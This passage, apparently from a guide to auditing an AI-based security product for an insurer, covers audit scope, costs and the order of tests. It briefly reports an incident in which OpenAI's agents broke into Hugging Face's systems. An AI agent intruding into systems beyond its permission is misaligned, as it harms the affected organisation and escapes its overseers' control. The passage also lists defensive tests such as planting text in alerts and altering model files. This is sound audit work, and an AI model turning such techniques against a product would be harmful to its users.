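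Control over an audit's scope can matter as much as money. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. Tarnwell's insurer can avoid some of these limits by choosing the auditor itself, perhaps sharing the cost with other customers. The contract should let the auditor add questions and publish a list of everything the vendor refused to show.

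### Cost and order

Published prices for such audits are scarce. Owotogbe and colleagues note that thorough robustness testing can take so much computing, time and infrastructure that it limits how much evidence an audit can collect. A code review like that of safetensors takes a couple of person-weeks, while training a full set of shadow models could occupy a large vendor's hardware for months. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* recommends that designers of security models publish an estimate of running costs. This would help in judging what a missed attack costs, and a buyer can use it to decide how much testing is worthwhile.

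The list and the threat model come first because they take little work and every later test depends on them. The records in step 9 should come next, since without the model's version an auditor can't say which model a result describes. After that, the insurer gets the most for its money from counting false alarms on its own programs, reading the rules and exceptions, altering the model file and planting text in test alerts. Most of this work takes days, and it covers the kinds of faults that have caused problems in real products.

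Time-ordered retraining takes longer, but a vendor that retrains regularly already has the means to do it. Attacks that need many queries and membership tests that need many shadow models can wait until a quicker check raises concern. For example, comparing training and test losses may show that a full membership test is unnecessary.

The order of the steps depends on what the buyer could lose. A software company that lets Tarnwell upload its unreleased programs should trace the training data before it installs anything. A hospital, where a wrong block could stop a ward's computers, might begin with the false-alarm and update tests. The auditor should repeat the quick tests in steps 5 and 8 after every model update, and the others about once a year or when the vendor changes its data sources or its language model.
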